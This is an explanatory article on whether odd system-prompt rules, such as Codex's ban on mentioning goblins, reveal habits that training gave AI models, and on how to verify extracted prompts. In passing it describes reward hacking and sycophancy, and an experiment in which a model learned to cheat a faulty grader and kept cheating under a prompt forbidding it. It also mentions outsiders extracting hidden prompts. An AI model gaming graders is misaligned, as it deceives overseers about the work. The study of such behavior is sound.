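# System prompt rules as evidence of quirks that training gave AI models

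## What a system prompt is and why its rules may reveal a model's quirks

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer of an AI assistant places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. When someone types a question into a chat app such as ChatGPT or Claude, the model receives the system prompt followed by the question as one continuous text, and answers by continuing it. Drew Breunig, who writes about building software on language models, compares the system prompt to the "settings" or "preferences" of an ordinary program. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publishes the system prompts for its own chat apps on a page titled *System Prompts*. There it mentions two modest uses, supplying the current date and encouraging habits such as writing code snippets in Markdown, a simple markup for formatting text.

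Much of a system prompt is mundane. The one that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 lists the company's products, gives the address of the support site, and offers guidance on people in distress and on contested politics. It also contains some oddly specific instructions. Claude should not use emojis unless the user does so or asks for them. It should try not to ask more than one question per reply. It should never use bullet points when it declines a request, since the extra care "can help soften the blow". An instruction like these, which requires or forbids one behavior, is a rule. A long prompt has room for many rules. Breunig counted 16,739 words in a Claude prompt that an outsider had talked the model into revealing in May 2025, although nearly 80 percent of it dealt with tools such as web search.

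When a system prompt contains an odd rule, readers may guess that the model was doing what the rule forbids, since nobody would bother to forbid something that never happens, and that it learned the behavior in training. This guess is often good, but it combines several inferences, and judging them requires some understanding of how a system prompt differs from training.

### The prompt and the weights

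A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to compute what is likely to come next in a given text. Training sets the weights. A system prompt changes only the text that the model continues, so the weights are the same with or without it.

Anthropic's published prompts apply to its apps and not to the API, the interface through which programmers send text to a model directly, so anyone with API access can see the difference a system prompt makes. The app's prompt for Claude Opus 4 included the model's exact name. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking the same model through the API what it was. It answered only that it was Claude, an AI assistant from Anthropic.

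A system prompt can change much more than a model's name. *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior* (Breunig, 2026), a study with the software firm nilenso, tested Opus 4.5 on the same programming problems under Anthropic's own system prompt and under the one OpenAI wrote for its coding tool Codex. The model solved the problems either way, but with Anthropic's prompt it tried something, looked at what broke and fixed it, while with OpenAI's it read the documentation first and then wrote the solution once. A good part of what users take for a model's character may therefore come from its system prompt, so anyone who wants to trace a behavior to training has to rule out the prompt as the cause.

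Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, and *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes the two usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate selected example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. The scores are often based on people's judgments of which of two answers is better.

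Either method can teach a model a habit that nobody asked for. If the people who write example answers happen to begin a third of them with the same cheerful word, the model learns that word along with the helpfulness they meant to teach. Rewards do the same thing less visibly. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character and system prompts at Anthropic, gave an example in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (November 2024). Some of the people who compare answers may care a lot about grammar, even about semicolons. Someone else looking at their choices might not see why they preferred one answer to another, but the model still learns the preference from the data. Many raters may have preferences like this, so the finished model can end up with leanings that no one chose.

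The problem is worse when the score doesn't capture what the developer cares about. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) name sycophancy and reward hacking as two results of imperfect training signals. A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear, and a model that reward hacks earns the score without doing the task, for instance by writing code that works only on the test cases supplied. A quirk is a recurring behavior that training produced and the developer did not intend.

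### Why a developer writes a rule instead of retraining

A developer who notices a quirk can change the model's weights or its prompt. Changing the weights means collecting new examples or repairing the reward signal, running the training, and checking that nothing else got worse. The prompt is a text file, and editing it can take less than a day. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic changed the prompt for Opus 4 twice without releasing a new version of the model. Askell describes patching a model through its prompt as "less robust but faster".

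Timing also matters, because a developer may discover a fault when the next model is already finished or well under way. For example, OpenAI gave Codex a rule against mentioning goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the reward signal behind the habit.

An earlier Claude prompt contained a rule against opening with "certainly", "of course", "absolutely" and similar words. Askell said the model had picked up a habit during training of starting nearly everything with "certainly". She listed the other words because the model would otherwise have swapped in a different affirmation. Anthropic later improved the training, the habit faded, and the company removed the rule. A rule like this, which a developer writes to suppress a behavior it has observed, is a patch.

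Her account also explains why many patches use absolute language. She does not mind if Claude sometimes opens with "sure", but she writes "never" so that it happens in perhaps a couple of percent of replies rather than 20 or 30 percent. The word "never" does not show how often the model misbehaved before, or that the developer regards a single lapse as a failure.

### Warning signs and hotfixes

Willison stated the usual inference on 25 May 2025, while reading the Claude 4 prompts. He wrote that one can often read a system prompt as "a detailed list of all of the things the model used to do" before the instructions forbade them. The prompts reminded him of warning signs, each of which hints that somebody once did something extremely stupid. He took a ban on lists in casual chat as a hint that language models tend to answer in lists, and the advice to ask no more than one question at a time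 as a hint that Claude had been a little too pushy.

The word "often" is needed in that sentence because the same prompt stated who had won the 2024 presidential election, which doesn't record any misconduct. The comparison with signs is also limited. A sign beside a pond may be there because one person fell in, or because an insurer worried that someone might, but it doesn't show how many people fall in or why.

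Breunig (2025) had reached a similar view slightly earlier that month in *Claude's System Prompt*, which called such rules hotfixes, a software engineering term for quick repairs that programmers ship before a proper fix is ready. His examples from the Claude 3.7 prompt included an instruction to count letters one by one, for when people ask how many R's a word contains, and an instruction to quote the premises of a classic puzzle before solving it, in case someone had altered it.

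This adds to Willison's reading the prediction that a stopgap rule should disappear once a later model has learned the correct behavior. In June 2025 Breunig compared the Claude 4 prompt with its predecessor and found that the old hotfixes were gone. The new model also counted the R's in "strawberry" correctly without the instruction. He concluded that Anthropic had almost certainly dealt with these faults in post-training.

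The evidence for that is mixed. Willison tried both tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, in the app and through the API. Both times, the model counted the R's correctly but failed an altered riddle. The riddle stated outright that a boy's surgeon was a man and the boy's father, yet the model answered that the boy must have two fathers. When Willison put the old puzzle instruction back into the system prompt, the model still needed a lot more prodding to solve the riddle. Anthropic had deleted the instruction while the fault remained, perhaps because it helped so little. Developers also delete rules for reasons unrelated to any one fault. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Anthropic made that cut to its coding tool's prompt after finding that its newer models do better with fewer instructions.

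It can be just as hard to tell why a new rule was added. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (September 2026) discussed a new instruction to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". He called it a good example of a hotfix and offered two possible explanations, that the overuse of "honestly" was hard to train out or that someone reported it too late. The rule fits both equally well, and he suggests checking whether it is still there in the next generation.

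nilenso's *How System Prompts Reveal Model Biases* (2026) goes further, claiming that when a developer repeats an instruction or resorts to capitals, such as MUST and NEVER, the struggle "proves that the model is biased in specific ways". A companion piece, nilenso's *Weird system prompt artefacts* (2026), is more careful and presents its readings of individual rules as conjectures. That caution is right, because rules have other origins. A rule may exist for legal reasons, as Willison suspects of a section on song lyrics that Anthropic added within days of news of a lawsuit by music publishers. It may also reflect company policy, as with Claude's reticence about its political opinions, or product design, as with the instruction to send questions about message limits to a support page. Some lines survive from an older prompt or were copied from another.

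### Three claims that a reader may draw from one rule

An invented rule shows how much the quick inference packs together. Suppose a developer's system prompt contains the line "The assistant does not end its answers with a proverb." A reader might conclude any of the following:

- The assistant used to end answers with proverbs.
- It did so because of its weights.
- A particular part of training, say the human ratings, put the habit there.

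The rule is some evidence that proverbs appeared in the model's answers, since that would be an ordinary reason to write it. Better evidence would be transcripts from before the rule appeared, complaints from users, or a statement by the developer. Enough transcripts could settle whether the proverbs appeared, but not why.

The proverbs might have come from somewhere other than the weights. Perhaps another line of the same prompt asks for homely warmth, or perhaps the users who complained write in proverbs themselves and the model matched their tone. Ruling out such sources requires running the model on many ordinary questions, first without the proverb rule and then without any system prompt. If the bare model still ends a large share of its answers with a proverb, the habit is in the weights. Willison's question through the API was a small test of this kind, but it produced only one answer,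 and detecting a habit that appears in one reply out of ten would take dozens.

Even a habit that is clearly in the weights, such as ending answers with a proverb, could have several causes in training. The pretraining text may have included many advice columns, a writer of example answers may have been fond of proverbs, or raters may have given slightly higher marks to answers that ended with one. Each of these can produce the same habit in the finished model, so talking to it does little to tell them apart. That takes records that outsiders rarely have, such as the reward scores for answers with and without a proverb, or copies of the model saved before and after each stage of training. Askell's account of "certainly" is strong testimony that the behavior occurred and that training produced it, but she called the habit an artifact of training without saying which part of training caused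 it.

It is still easy to guess at the cause of a quirk. In the prompt for Codex, OpenAI tells the model to call its editing tool apply_patch and never "applypatch" or "apply-patch". nilenso suspects that the misspellings were older names for the tool that were used during reinforcement learning and stayed in the model's weights. That may well be true, but nilenso based the guess on the rule's wording and some experience of how models usually handle tool names, and had no training records.

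Each of the three claims presupposes the one before it, so none can be more probable than the one before. As an example with invented numbers, a reader might be 90 percent sure that the proverbs occurred, 70 percent sure that the weights were responsible if the proverbs did occur, and 30 percent sure that the ratings were the cause if the weights were responsible. The claim about the weights then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 percent, and the claim about the ratings has a probability of 0.63 × 0.3, or about 19 percent.

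## The ban on goblins in OpenAI's Codex and its cause in training

In April 2026 people noticed the ban on goblins in Codex's system prompt and guessed at the reason for it. Within days OpenAI published an investigation of the habit behind the rule, so those guesses can be compared with the company's explanation. Outsiders can rarely check their reading of an odd rule this way.

### What outsiders saw in April 2026

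OpenAI publishes the code of Codex CLI, the terminal version of its coding tool, including the system prompt for GPT-5.5. On his blog on 28 April, Willison (2026) quoted a line of the prompt that forbids the model to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures unless the subject is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* printed the surrounding text, in which the line appears twice, once after an instruction to match the tone of the final answer to the model's personality and once after a ban on platitudes that contrast a good course of action with an obviously bad one.

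The rule would be poor evidence about GPT-5.5 in particular if Codex had also used it for earlier models. OpenAI's later account suggests that the rule was new, since the company added it after employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins. But OpenAI did not say that the instructions for earlier models lacked it. Codex keeps separate instructions for each model, so comparing them would show whether the rule was new. There is some reason to check, because Exame's *OpenAI se mobiliza para conter interesse espontâneo do ChatGPT por goblins* (2026) reported four copies of the line in the source code, two more than Gizmodo quoted.

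That same day, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, made the usual assumption about such a rule, that the model "would otherwise mention goblins a lot". He reasoned that developers usually keep a system prompt as short as possible, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. Gizmodo considered whether the animals were canary words, which developers plant in a prompt to detect attempts to tamper with it, but thought this unlikely because canary words would probably be more random than a list of creatures. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, which Nick Pash, who works on Codex at OpenAI, denied.

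Chat logs and screenshots also showed models using such words. Barron Roth, a Google employee, searched his chat logs with agents that ran on GPT-5.5 through OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate a computer. At least one agent had used "goblin" several times in a day, apparently where a person would write "thingy". Pash replied that "this is indeed one of the reasons". Exame describes screenshots in which the model wrote of "goblin bandwidth" and offered a shorter "goblin version" of an answer. In another exchange, it wrote that it would rather babysit a process than leave a "performance gremlin" running alone. An OpenAI engineer apologized for that exchange and said he thought the company had already fixed the problem.

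### What OpenAI found

OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April. The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the investigators to include those words. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI did not think this especially alarming at the time. It has not published the starting rates, so both words may still have been rare after the increase.

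Mentions of the creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they occurred. ChatGPT let users choose among several personalities, each with its own system prompt. The prompt for "Nerdy" described an enthusiastic, playful mentor and included the instruction "You must undercut pretension through playful use of language." Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin".

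Given those two percentages, the average response with the Nerdy personality had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response without it. Nerdy responses mentioned goblins at about 27 times the overall average rate (66.7 / 2.5), and all other responses at about a third of that average (33.3 / 97.5).

OpenAI took the concentration of creature mentions under the Nerdy personality as evidence that a general internet fashion wasn't the cause, since a fashion should have spread more evenly. The concentration alone didn't show that training was at fault, because the Nerdy prompt asked for playful language and people who chose it may have talked about fantasy games more than most. OpenAI thought the prompt partly explained the quirkiness. But mentions of the creatures had become more common from one model to the next, so the company suspected that training the models to follow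 personality instructions was amplifying them.

OpenAI then examined the rewards, using Codex to help compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. It compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. Without this restriction, a task such as writing a fantasy story could produce both goblins and high scores even if the reward didn't favor goblins. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

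That percentage is the share of datasets in which the reward favored answers that mentioned creatures. OpenAI has not said how much higher those answers scored. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the word "goblin" from that of the playful sentence around it, which may have scored well for other reasons. This distinction hardly matters for the model's habits, because training reinforces the whole answer, including the word "goblin".

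### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality

The reward explained why goblins became more common under the Nerdy prompt, but not why a third of all goblin mentions came from other responses, because OpenAI had applied the reward only in the Nerdy condition. The company therefore tracked how often the creatures appeared as training progressed, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

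Even after a relative rise of this kind, goblins can remain much more common with the Nerdy prompt than without it. To use invented numbers, suppose goblins went from 1 in 100 answers to 5 in 100 with the prompt, and from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 without it. Both rates have grown fivefold, but the prompt still makes a goblin a hundred times more likely. The habit can therefore spread to ordinary conversations and still look, in a count of production traffic, as if it belonged to one personality.

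OpenAI concluded that the broader habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training. All the personalities share the same weights, and reinforcement learning offers no guarantee that a change made under one prompt will stay there. The company also described how later training can strengthen such a habit:

1. A reward favors playful answers.
2. Some of the favored answers contain a verbal tic, such as "goblin".
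3. The model produces the tic more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. The developer uses some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns from them to produce the tic still more readily.

In the fourth step, the tic can spread beyond its original setting if the developer reuses an answer containing it in training unrelated to personalities. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. These examples could have fed such a loop, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that trained the same model without them, so it is unknown how much of the habit came from the loop.

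OpenAI's explanation prompted Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) to test, in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, whether a habit trained under one system prompt also appears under others. They fine-tuned two small open models on answers that always contained the word "goblin", using the same system prompt for every question. They then asked new questions under that prompt and under others. A Llama model trained with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 60.1 percent of its answers under that prompt and in 50.5 percent, on average, under the others.

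The goblin habit spread less from some prompts than from others. After training under a prompt for a playful mentor, the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the other prompts. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely a prompt's character resembles the model's default character, which is how it behaves without special instructions. They measured this resemblance inside the model before training, across 15 prompts and four behaviors. The further a prompt was from the default, the more the trained behavior tended to stay limited to that prompt, with correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

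Earlier training also affected the average gap between conditions, which shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8 when the researchers first taught a model to mention goblins without any system prompt and then taught it the same thing under a distinctive prompt. Companies also train their models in many stages, so a later stage may spread a habit that an earlier one would have kept confined.

The playful mentor result does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding, even though Nerdy was also a distinctive personality. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap in percentage points, while OpenAI compared relative growth. A habit that is 78 times as common in one condition as elsewhere can be narrow when measured in percentage points even if it grew at the same relative rate everywhere.

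The goblin experiments used supervised examples instead of rewards, and much smaller models than OpenAI's, so they show only that such a spread can happen. Another experiment in the paper used reinforcement learning. The researchers gave a model coding problems with a faulty grader, which it learned to cheat. The model cheated in 49.8 percent of its answers under the training prompt and in 53.6 percent under a prompt that forbade cheating. A behavior rewarded under one prompt can therefore appear under another, even one that forbids it.

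### Why GPT-5.5 needed the rule

In March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and goblins became less common in that model's production traffic. The company also removed the reward that favored them and filtered out training data containing creature words, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even when OpenAI left Nerdy out of the comparison. Employees who tried GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed immediately, and the company added the rule as a patch.

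OpenAI's post ends with a command for people who would rather keep the goblins. It works in four steps:

1. It creates an empty temporary file.
2. It opens the list of models that Codex stores on the user's computer, finds the entry for GPT-5.5 and extracts its instructions as plain text.
3. It copies those instructions to the temporary file, leaving out every line that contains "goblins", in capitals or lower case.
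4. It starts Codex with GPT-5.5 and the edited instructions.

In the text that Gizmodo printed, each copy of the rule starts on a new line, so the filter removes both. It leaves the other instructions in place, including those about personality. Anyone with access to Codex can therefore give it the same tasks with and without the rule and count how often it mentions the creatures. OpenAI published no such counts, so its post does not show how well the rule worked.

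### How much outsiders got right

People who inferred from the rule that GPT-5.5 had been mentioning goblins were correct. All six creatures that the rule named were also among the tic words that OpenAI identified. The general ban on "other animals or creatures" was less informative, since it could suggest that the model also overused frogs, and OpenAI found that it mostly did not. The broad wording may have been there only to keep the model from switching to another creature, which is why Anthropic's rule against "certainly" listed several similar words.

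It is still unclear how often each animal appeared. OpenAI reported percentage increases only for "goblin" and "gremlin", and the 66.7 percent figure covers only "goblin". Pigeons may have been nearly as common as goblins or may have appeared only a handful of times. OpenAI also gave no rate per answer, so Mollick's "a lot" is hard to judge. Nor has OpenAI explained why the rule appears twice, though Gizmodo took the repetition as a sign of the rule's importance.

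The rule alone could not show that the model's weights were causing it to mention goblins. One copy of the rule came directly after an instruction about personality, so another part of the Codex prompt might have been encouraging the goblins. Roth's logs were inconclusive for a similar reason. According to Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’*, OpenClaw relies on personas that users select, and a playful persona might lead to playful words.

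Better evidence came from Arena, also known as LMArena, a site where people chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In a statement reproduced in the LessWrong post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, Arena plotted how often successive GPT models used "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words, and confirmed the rise. It said there was "no anti-gremlin system instruction on our side". The words therefore appeared outside Codex and OpenClaw, as one would expect if the habit came from the model's weights. Exame adds that Arena saw the increase especially when GPT-5.5 ran without its high-thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering.

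*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also describes attempts to produce goblins through the API, both with the Codex prompt and with no system prompt. Most tests used ten runs per model. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time under both conditions. Asked for a favorite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", it never chose "goblin", although GPT-5.2 did so in eight of ten runs without a system prompt. GPT-5.5 also mentioned no goblins when asked an open question about fantasy and adventure. The article treats these results as evidence against a cause in training and leans slightly toward the idea that coding personas sometimes bring out a weak "goblin mode".

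OpenAI's findings contradict that conclusion, and the test was poorly suited to finding the habit. The rewarded behavior was a metaphor in running prose, but most of the questions allowed only a one-word answer. All the runs used high reasoning, while Arena had seen the increase especially without it. The samples were also small. None of the ten answers to the question about fantasy mentioned goblins, but a model that mentioned them in a quarter of its answers would still produce that result about once in 18 attempts (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056).

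Outsiders had little evidence about the cause in training. One hypothesis quoted in the post was that a model trying too hard to write well becomes fixated on one or two tricks, such as mentioning goblins. A commenter suggested that the model had used "gremlin" in its old engineering sense of a mysterious fault, and that whoever wrote the prompt mistook this for an obsession with creatures. The first idea describes what happened fairly well but does not identify what taught the model the trick. The second fits poorly with the raccoons and pigeons in the training data.

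A reader could not have traced the rule to the Nerdy reward from its text alone. The rule was for a coding tool, while the reward came from a ChatGPT personality that OpenAI had already retired and never offered with GPT-5.5. Tracing the connection required OpenAI's production counts by personality, reward scores for paired answers, and samples from different points in training.

The causal account is OpenAI's own, and nobody outside the company can repeat the audit. The account is credible because OpenAI described a mistake in its own training, the separate pieces of evidence agree, and Arena independently confirmed the rise in creature words. Still, OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward, which would have been the most direct test.

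Later models offer a weaker test of the same idea. 爱范儿's *一夜之间，GPT-5.6来了，Codex没了，Claude急了* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch of GPT-5.6 in July, includes an OpenAI researcher's statement that the company had fixed the problem in that model and that goblins would now appear in moderation, where they were cute or appropriate. If so, the improvement fits OpenAI's explanation. It would not show whether removing the reward or filtering the training data was responsible, because the company had done both before GPT-5.6 came out.

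## Establishing which instructions the model received

In the goblin case, OpenAI had released Codex's instructions, so readers could check them directly. Often a reader has only a screenshot, a quotation on social media, or a file that somebody says came from the product. Before asking why a developer wrote a rule, the reader needs to know the exact text the model received, as well as the model, the product, and the date.

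A model's instructions can vary by product and date. In October 2025, Anthropic's published chat-app prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for thorough responses to complex questions. Claude Code, the company's coding tool, ran on the same model, but its instructions described a concise response as generally shorter than four lines, according to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes*. Someone who had used the model only in Claude Code might attribute its brevity to training. The date matters too, because a model can have more than one published prompt. Haiku 4.5 has had one dated 15 October 2025 and another dated 18 January 2026, and Opus 4 has also had more than one.

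### Anthropic's published prompts

Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024 and has promised to log changes to them, according to the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a comparison of nine AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The archive goes back to the Claude 3 models of July 2024. When Willison looked in September 2026, each model had its own page with one or more dated prompts. He keeps copies in a public repository that checks for changes once a day, which helps if Anthropic rearranges its pages.

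A dated page of this kind is very good evidence that a rule was present in the apps, but much weaker evidence that a rule was absent, because Anthropic describes these texts only as the "core" system prompts. The archive doesn't cover the API or the agent products Claude Code and Cowork.

Even for the chat apps, the published text omits the tool descriptions, which explain what each tool does and how to use it. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) reports asking Opus 4.7 which tools it had. The model listed 23, including tools for checking the weather, displaying recipes and searching past conversations.

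The model may also receive instructions after a conversation has begun. The prompts that Anthropic published for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 mention reminders that the company may add to the end of a person's message, since Claude can forget its instructions in a long conversation. The page doesn't include the reminders' text. If Claude's tone changes late in a long chat, a reminder may be the reason, but a reader of the published prompt couldn't check.

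### The missing rules for ending conversations

Willison found another gap when he compared the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The published Fable 5 prompt allowed Claude to use a tool named end_conversation when someone mistreated it, after a single warning. The Fable 5.1 prompt doesn't mention the tool and instructs Claude to stay helpful and keep its self-respect when a person becomes abusive. Anyone comparing the two pages would reasonably conclude that Anthropic had dropped the rules for ending conversations.

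But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, the model's answer described two uses. Claude could end a chat at the user's request, once the user had confirmed that they understood this was permanent. As a last resort, it could also end a chat with a persistently abusive person, after several attempts to redirect the conversation and a clear warning. According to the model's output, these rules were in one of several blocks of text that follow the core prompt, depending on which features are on, and other blocks covered memory, web search and file creation.

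Willison concluded that Anthropic had not published crucial parts of the prompt. He is probably right, but a model's account of its own prompt needs confirmation from other evidence, because a language model can write a plausible description of a system prompt it never received.

A model can also reproduce instructions that it learned in training. The Future of Life Institute describes a document of about 14,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that outsiders extracted from Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic confirmed that the document was authentic, but the company had used it for training, so a reader who took it for a system prompt would have been wrong about what the model received in conversation.

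Fable 5.1 could have learned its rules for ending chats in the same way. It wasn't simply repeating the published Fable 5 prompt, which called for a single warning and did not ask for several attempts to redirect. Its description of separate blocks also has some support, since the extracted copy of the Fable 5.1 prompt that Breunig worked from contains sections on memory and web search. Confirmation from Anthropic would settle the matter, but an extracted copy doesn't, because it may depend on what the model wrote.

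### What other developers publish

Most developers publish less than Anthropic. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no transparency about the system prompts of deployed models at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Its *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) had reported the same the previous November for all of these companies except Mistral. The finding is correct for ChatGPT but too broad for OpenAI as a whole, because Codex's instructions are public. The EU's code of practice for AI calls for signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model, but the measure doesn't mention public release.

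xAI, the maker of Grok, publishes prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. It began doing so after two incidents in 2025 in which, it said, someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorization. Its record shows why a published prompt may not match the one in use. In July 2025 xAI blamed antisemitic posts by Grok partly on a prompt line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison found that this line had never appeared in the published history, and noted that xAI updated the repository by hand. A reader relying on the repository would have missed the very instruction that xAI considered responsible.

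As of July 2026, xAI had last updated those prompts in December 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. That may be why Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab publishing the prompts for its chat products. As of late 2026, Anthropic is the only one of the nine companies known to keep a current, dated archive of prompts for a chat app, and that archive covers only the core prompt.

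### Instructions in open-source products

A product with public code can provide better evidence than a web page, because users can inspect the copy that runs on their own computers. In *The Goblin Incident*, Vaughan (2026) advises Codex users to read the local file that OpenAI's goblin command takes its text from. If that file differs from the latest version on GitHub, the local file shows what the user's copy of Codex was using.

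The Codex text applies only to that product, so its ban on goblins doesn't show that ChatGPT had the same rule, even where both products used GPT-5.5. Gizmodo described the text as what looks like the entire system prompt for GPT-5.5 "in a coding context". Codex may also add instructions to it, since OpenAI labels it "base_instructions", according to Willison.

xAI released the code of its coding tool in July 2026, as Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, reports. The release includes a file with the main system prompt, but the code arrived as a single upload with no earlier versions. It can't show whether a rule was there a month before. Claude Code is not open source, although parts of its instructions are visible while it runs.

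### Judging an extracted prompt

For many products, the only available system prompt is a copy that outsiders obtained. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) studied 407 prompts from 62 companies in four public collections. Only 31 were official texts, all from Anthropic. The researchers could not verify whether the other 376 were accurate, complete or correctly dated.

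An extracted prompt is more credible if separate people obtained the same text, because when a model makes up its instructions, the details will probably vary from one attempt to the next. Few extracted prompts can be checked this way, since 341 of the 407 files had no near-duplicate in the material. Where copies do agree, their agreement counts as evidence only if they were obtained separately, and two collections may have copied the same post.

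When the developer has published part of the prompt, that part should also appear in the extracted copy. Patsakis and colleagues could make this comparison for five Claude prompts. They split each published text into overlapping five-word sequences and counted how many appeared verbatim in the extracted file.

| Model | Words in published prompt | Words in extracted copy | Published text found in the copy |
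|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |

The measure is strict, because changing a single word breaks up to five sequences. A copy with one changed word in every twenty would score only about 75 percent, so the 76 percent for Opus 4.7 could reflect small edits throughout or a missing section. The 38 percent for Sonnet 4.6 calls for more caution, because that file might come from a different date or product, or might be inaccurate, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which.

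A high score is evidence that the part of an extracted copy that overlaps with the published text is genuine. It is much weaker evidence for the other 17,000 or so words in a typical copy, since anyone could paste Anthropic's published prompt into an invented document. Those extra words also differ in content. By the researchers' rough automatic classification, safety policy made up 34.5 percent of the published prompts but 8.9 percent of the extracted ones, while instructions about tools made up 17.1 percent of the published prompts and 57.2 percent of the extracted ones.

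The extracted Fable 5.1 prompt that Breunig used does fairly well on this check. Its rule against "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" matches the published wording that Willison quoted. Both sources also show that Anthropic removed the same rules against encouraging people to keep talking to Claude.

When no prompt has been published, a model's behavior can help show whether it received a claimed instruction, provided that the instruction predicts something unusual. The published Fable 5.1 prompt includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude declines to draw Sonic, a video-game character, and offers a skateboarding axolotl. When Willison sent the same request, Fable 5.1 offered a skateboarding axolotl in almost the same words. Hardly any other instruction would have led it to suggest that animal. A short answer would be poor evidence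 for a claimed rule about brevity, because many prompts and kinds of training could produce one.

The axolotl could still have come from training on the same example. Sending the request through the API without a system prompt would help rule that out. Another option is to ask about events the model can't have learned about in training. In August, Willison (2026) quoted a notice in the Opus 5 prompt about Anthropic suspending access to two models on 12 June and restoring it on 1 July. According to the notice, this happened after Claude's training data ended. If the model can give those dates in a new chat with web search and memory turned off, it very likely received them in its instructions. A correct answer would confirm that notice but not the rest of an extracted prompt.

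### Mistakes that follow from the wrong text

A reader who mistakes the core prompt for the whole prompt may attribute a behavior to training when an unpublished instruction caused it. The extracted Fable 5 prompt in Breunig's comparison suggested one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task, and five to ten for deeper research. According to Fable 5.1, Anthropic doesn't publish some blocks of the prompt, including the guidelines on web search. Someone who noticed that Fable 5 usually ran about four searches for a medium task, and found no such rule on Anthropic's page, might call this a trained quirk even though the model could have been following its instructions.

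The opposite mistake is to assume that a rule applied where it didn't. Anthropic's app prompt for Opus 4.6 told Claude to avoid "genuinely", but the model never received that rule through the API. A researcher who tested Opus 4.6 that way would be wrong to conclude that the model ignored the rule if it used the word often, or that the rule suppressed the word if the model rarely used it.

Errors about dates are especially likely with extracted prompts. Patsakis and colleagues counted an average of 15,049 words added or removed between consecutive versions in one series of extracted Claude prompts, compared with 1,319 for Anthropic's published Sonnet prompts. They warn against treating a series of extracted copies as a history of the product, so a rule that is missing from an older copy may have been in the prompt all along.

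### What to record

Before inferring anything from a rule, a reader should write down:

- the exact wording of the rule and the instructions around it, with a saved copy of the whole text;
- the full name and version of the model;
- the product, such as the chat app, the coding tool or the API, and any personality or other setting the user had chosen;
- the date of the text and the date of the behavior it is supposed to explain;
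- where the text came from, and for an extracted prompt, who obtained it and when;
- which other instructions the model may have received, including tool descriptions, memory and reminders;
- for an extracted prompt, whether separate copies agree, how much of any published text it contains, and which passages the model's behavior supports.

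## Judging why a rule was written

Once readers have an accurate copy of a rule, they can ask why the developer wrote it. A rule written because of a lawsuit or a product limit may reveal little about the model's habits.
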